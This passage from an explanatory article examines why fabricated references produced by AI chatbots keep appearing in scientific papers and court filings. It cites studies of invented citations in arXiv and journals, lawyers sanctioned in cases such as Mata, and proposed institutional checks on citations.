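The study also found that names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than names in genuine ones to match any known researcher, so many of the names were invented too. The researchers whose names did match had published 68.8% more papers than those in a comparable sample of real references, so prominent scientists were being credited with work that nobody did.

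Michael Black had predicted this when Galactica was online, and had also predicted that other authors would copy the false references. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. These entries make references harder to check, because a hurried author may find one and wrongly treat it as proof that the paper exists.

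### What the persistence suggests about warnings and checking

In 2023, Willison suspected that the publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but called this assumption naive two years later. In science, the steepest increase in fabricated references began in the middle of 2024, a year after the sanctions, when the press had already reported that chatbots invent references.

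The counts do not prove that the warnings had no effect, because the use of AI grew at the same time. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. When many more people use a tool, errors can increase even if each user becomes more careful. Hicks also notes that most of the court decisions involve people representing themselves, who have less reason to follow legal news and often cannot afford a lawyer who does.

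A lack of information can't explain every case, though. The lawyer in *Kumar* and those in Nevada had already seen their own false citations exposed, a stronger warning than any newspaper article. Schwartz kept defending the cases after Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find them. These are extreme examples, and lawyers who learned from a first mistake would not be among them. But they make it doubtful that a better on-screen notice would have prevented every incident.

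Where a warning appears also matters. If the prosecutor's reference did come from an AI answer above a list of search results, a notice on a chatbot's homepage could not have helped. People using a search engine have good reason to think it found what it shows them. Schwartz wrongly believed the same about ChatGPT. Search engines now display generated text next to real results, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

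Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, but he testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." A specific warning that ChatGPT invents cases might have led him to suspect the case rather than blame the database. Castel did not accept that Schwartz was still unaware of this possibility by May, so his ignorance excuses at most the early part of his conduct.

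In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, and Avianca's lawyers needed two weeks to find them. Authors and reviewers at journals have no such opponent. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who are not required to check references systematically. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. Like LoDuca, editors and reviewers evidently did not check citations closely.

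Institutions can check references without relying on each author's caution. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to court rules that requires verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, for comparing AI's work with real court records. A journal could look up every cited title before sending a paper to reviewers.

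Such checks will not catch a citation to a real case that does not support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version and admitted having revised the original with AI. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately, which the defendants discovered by reading the decisions.
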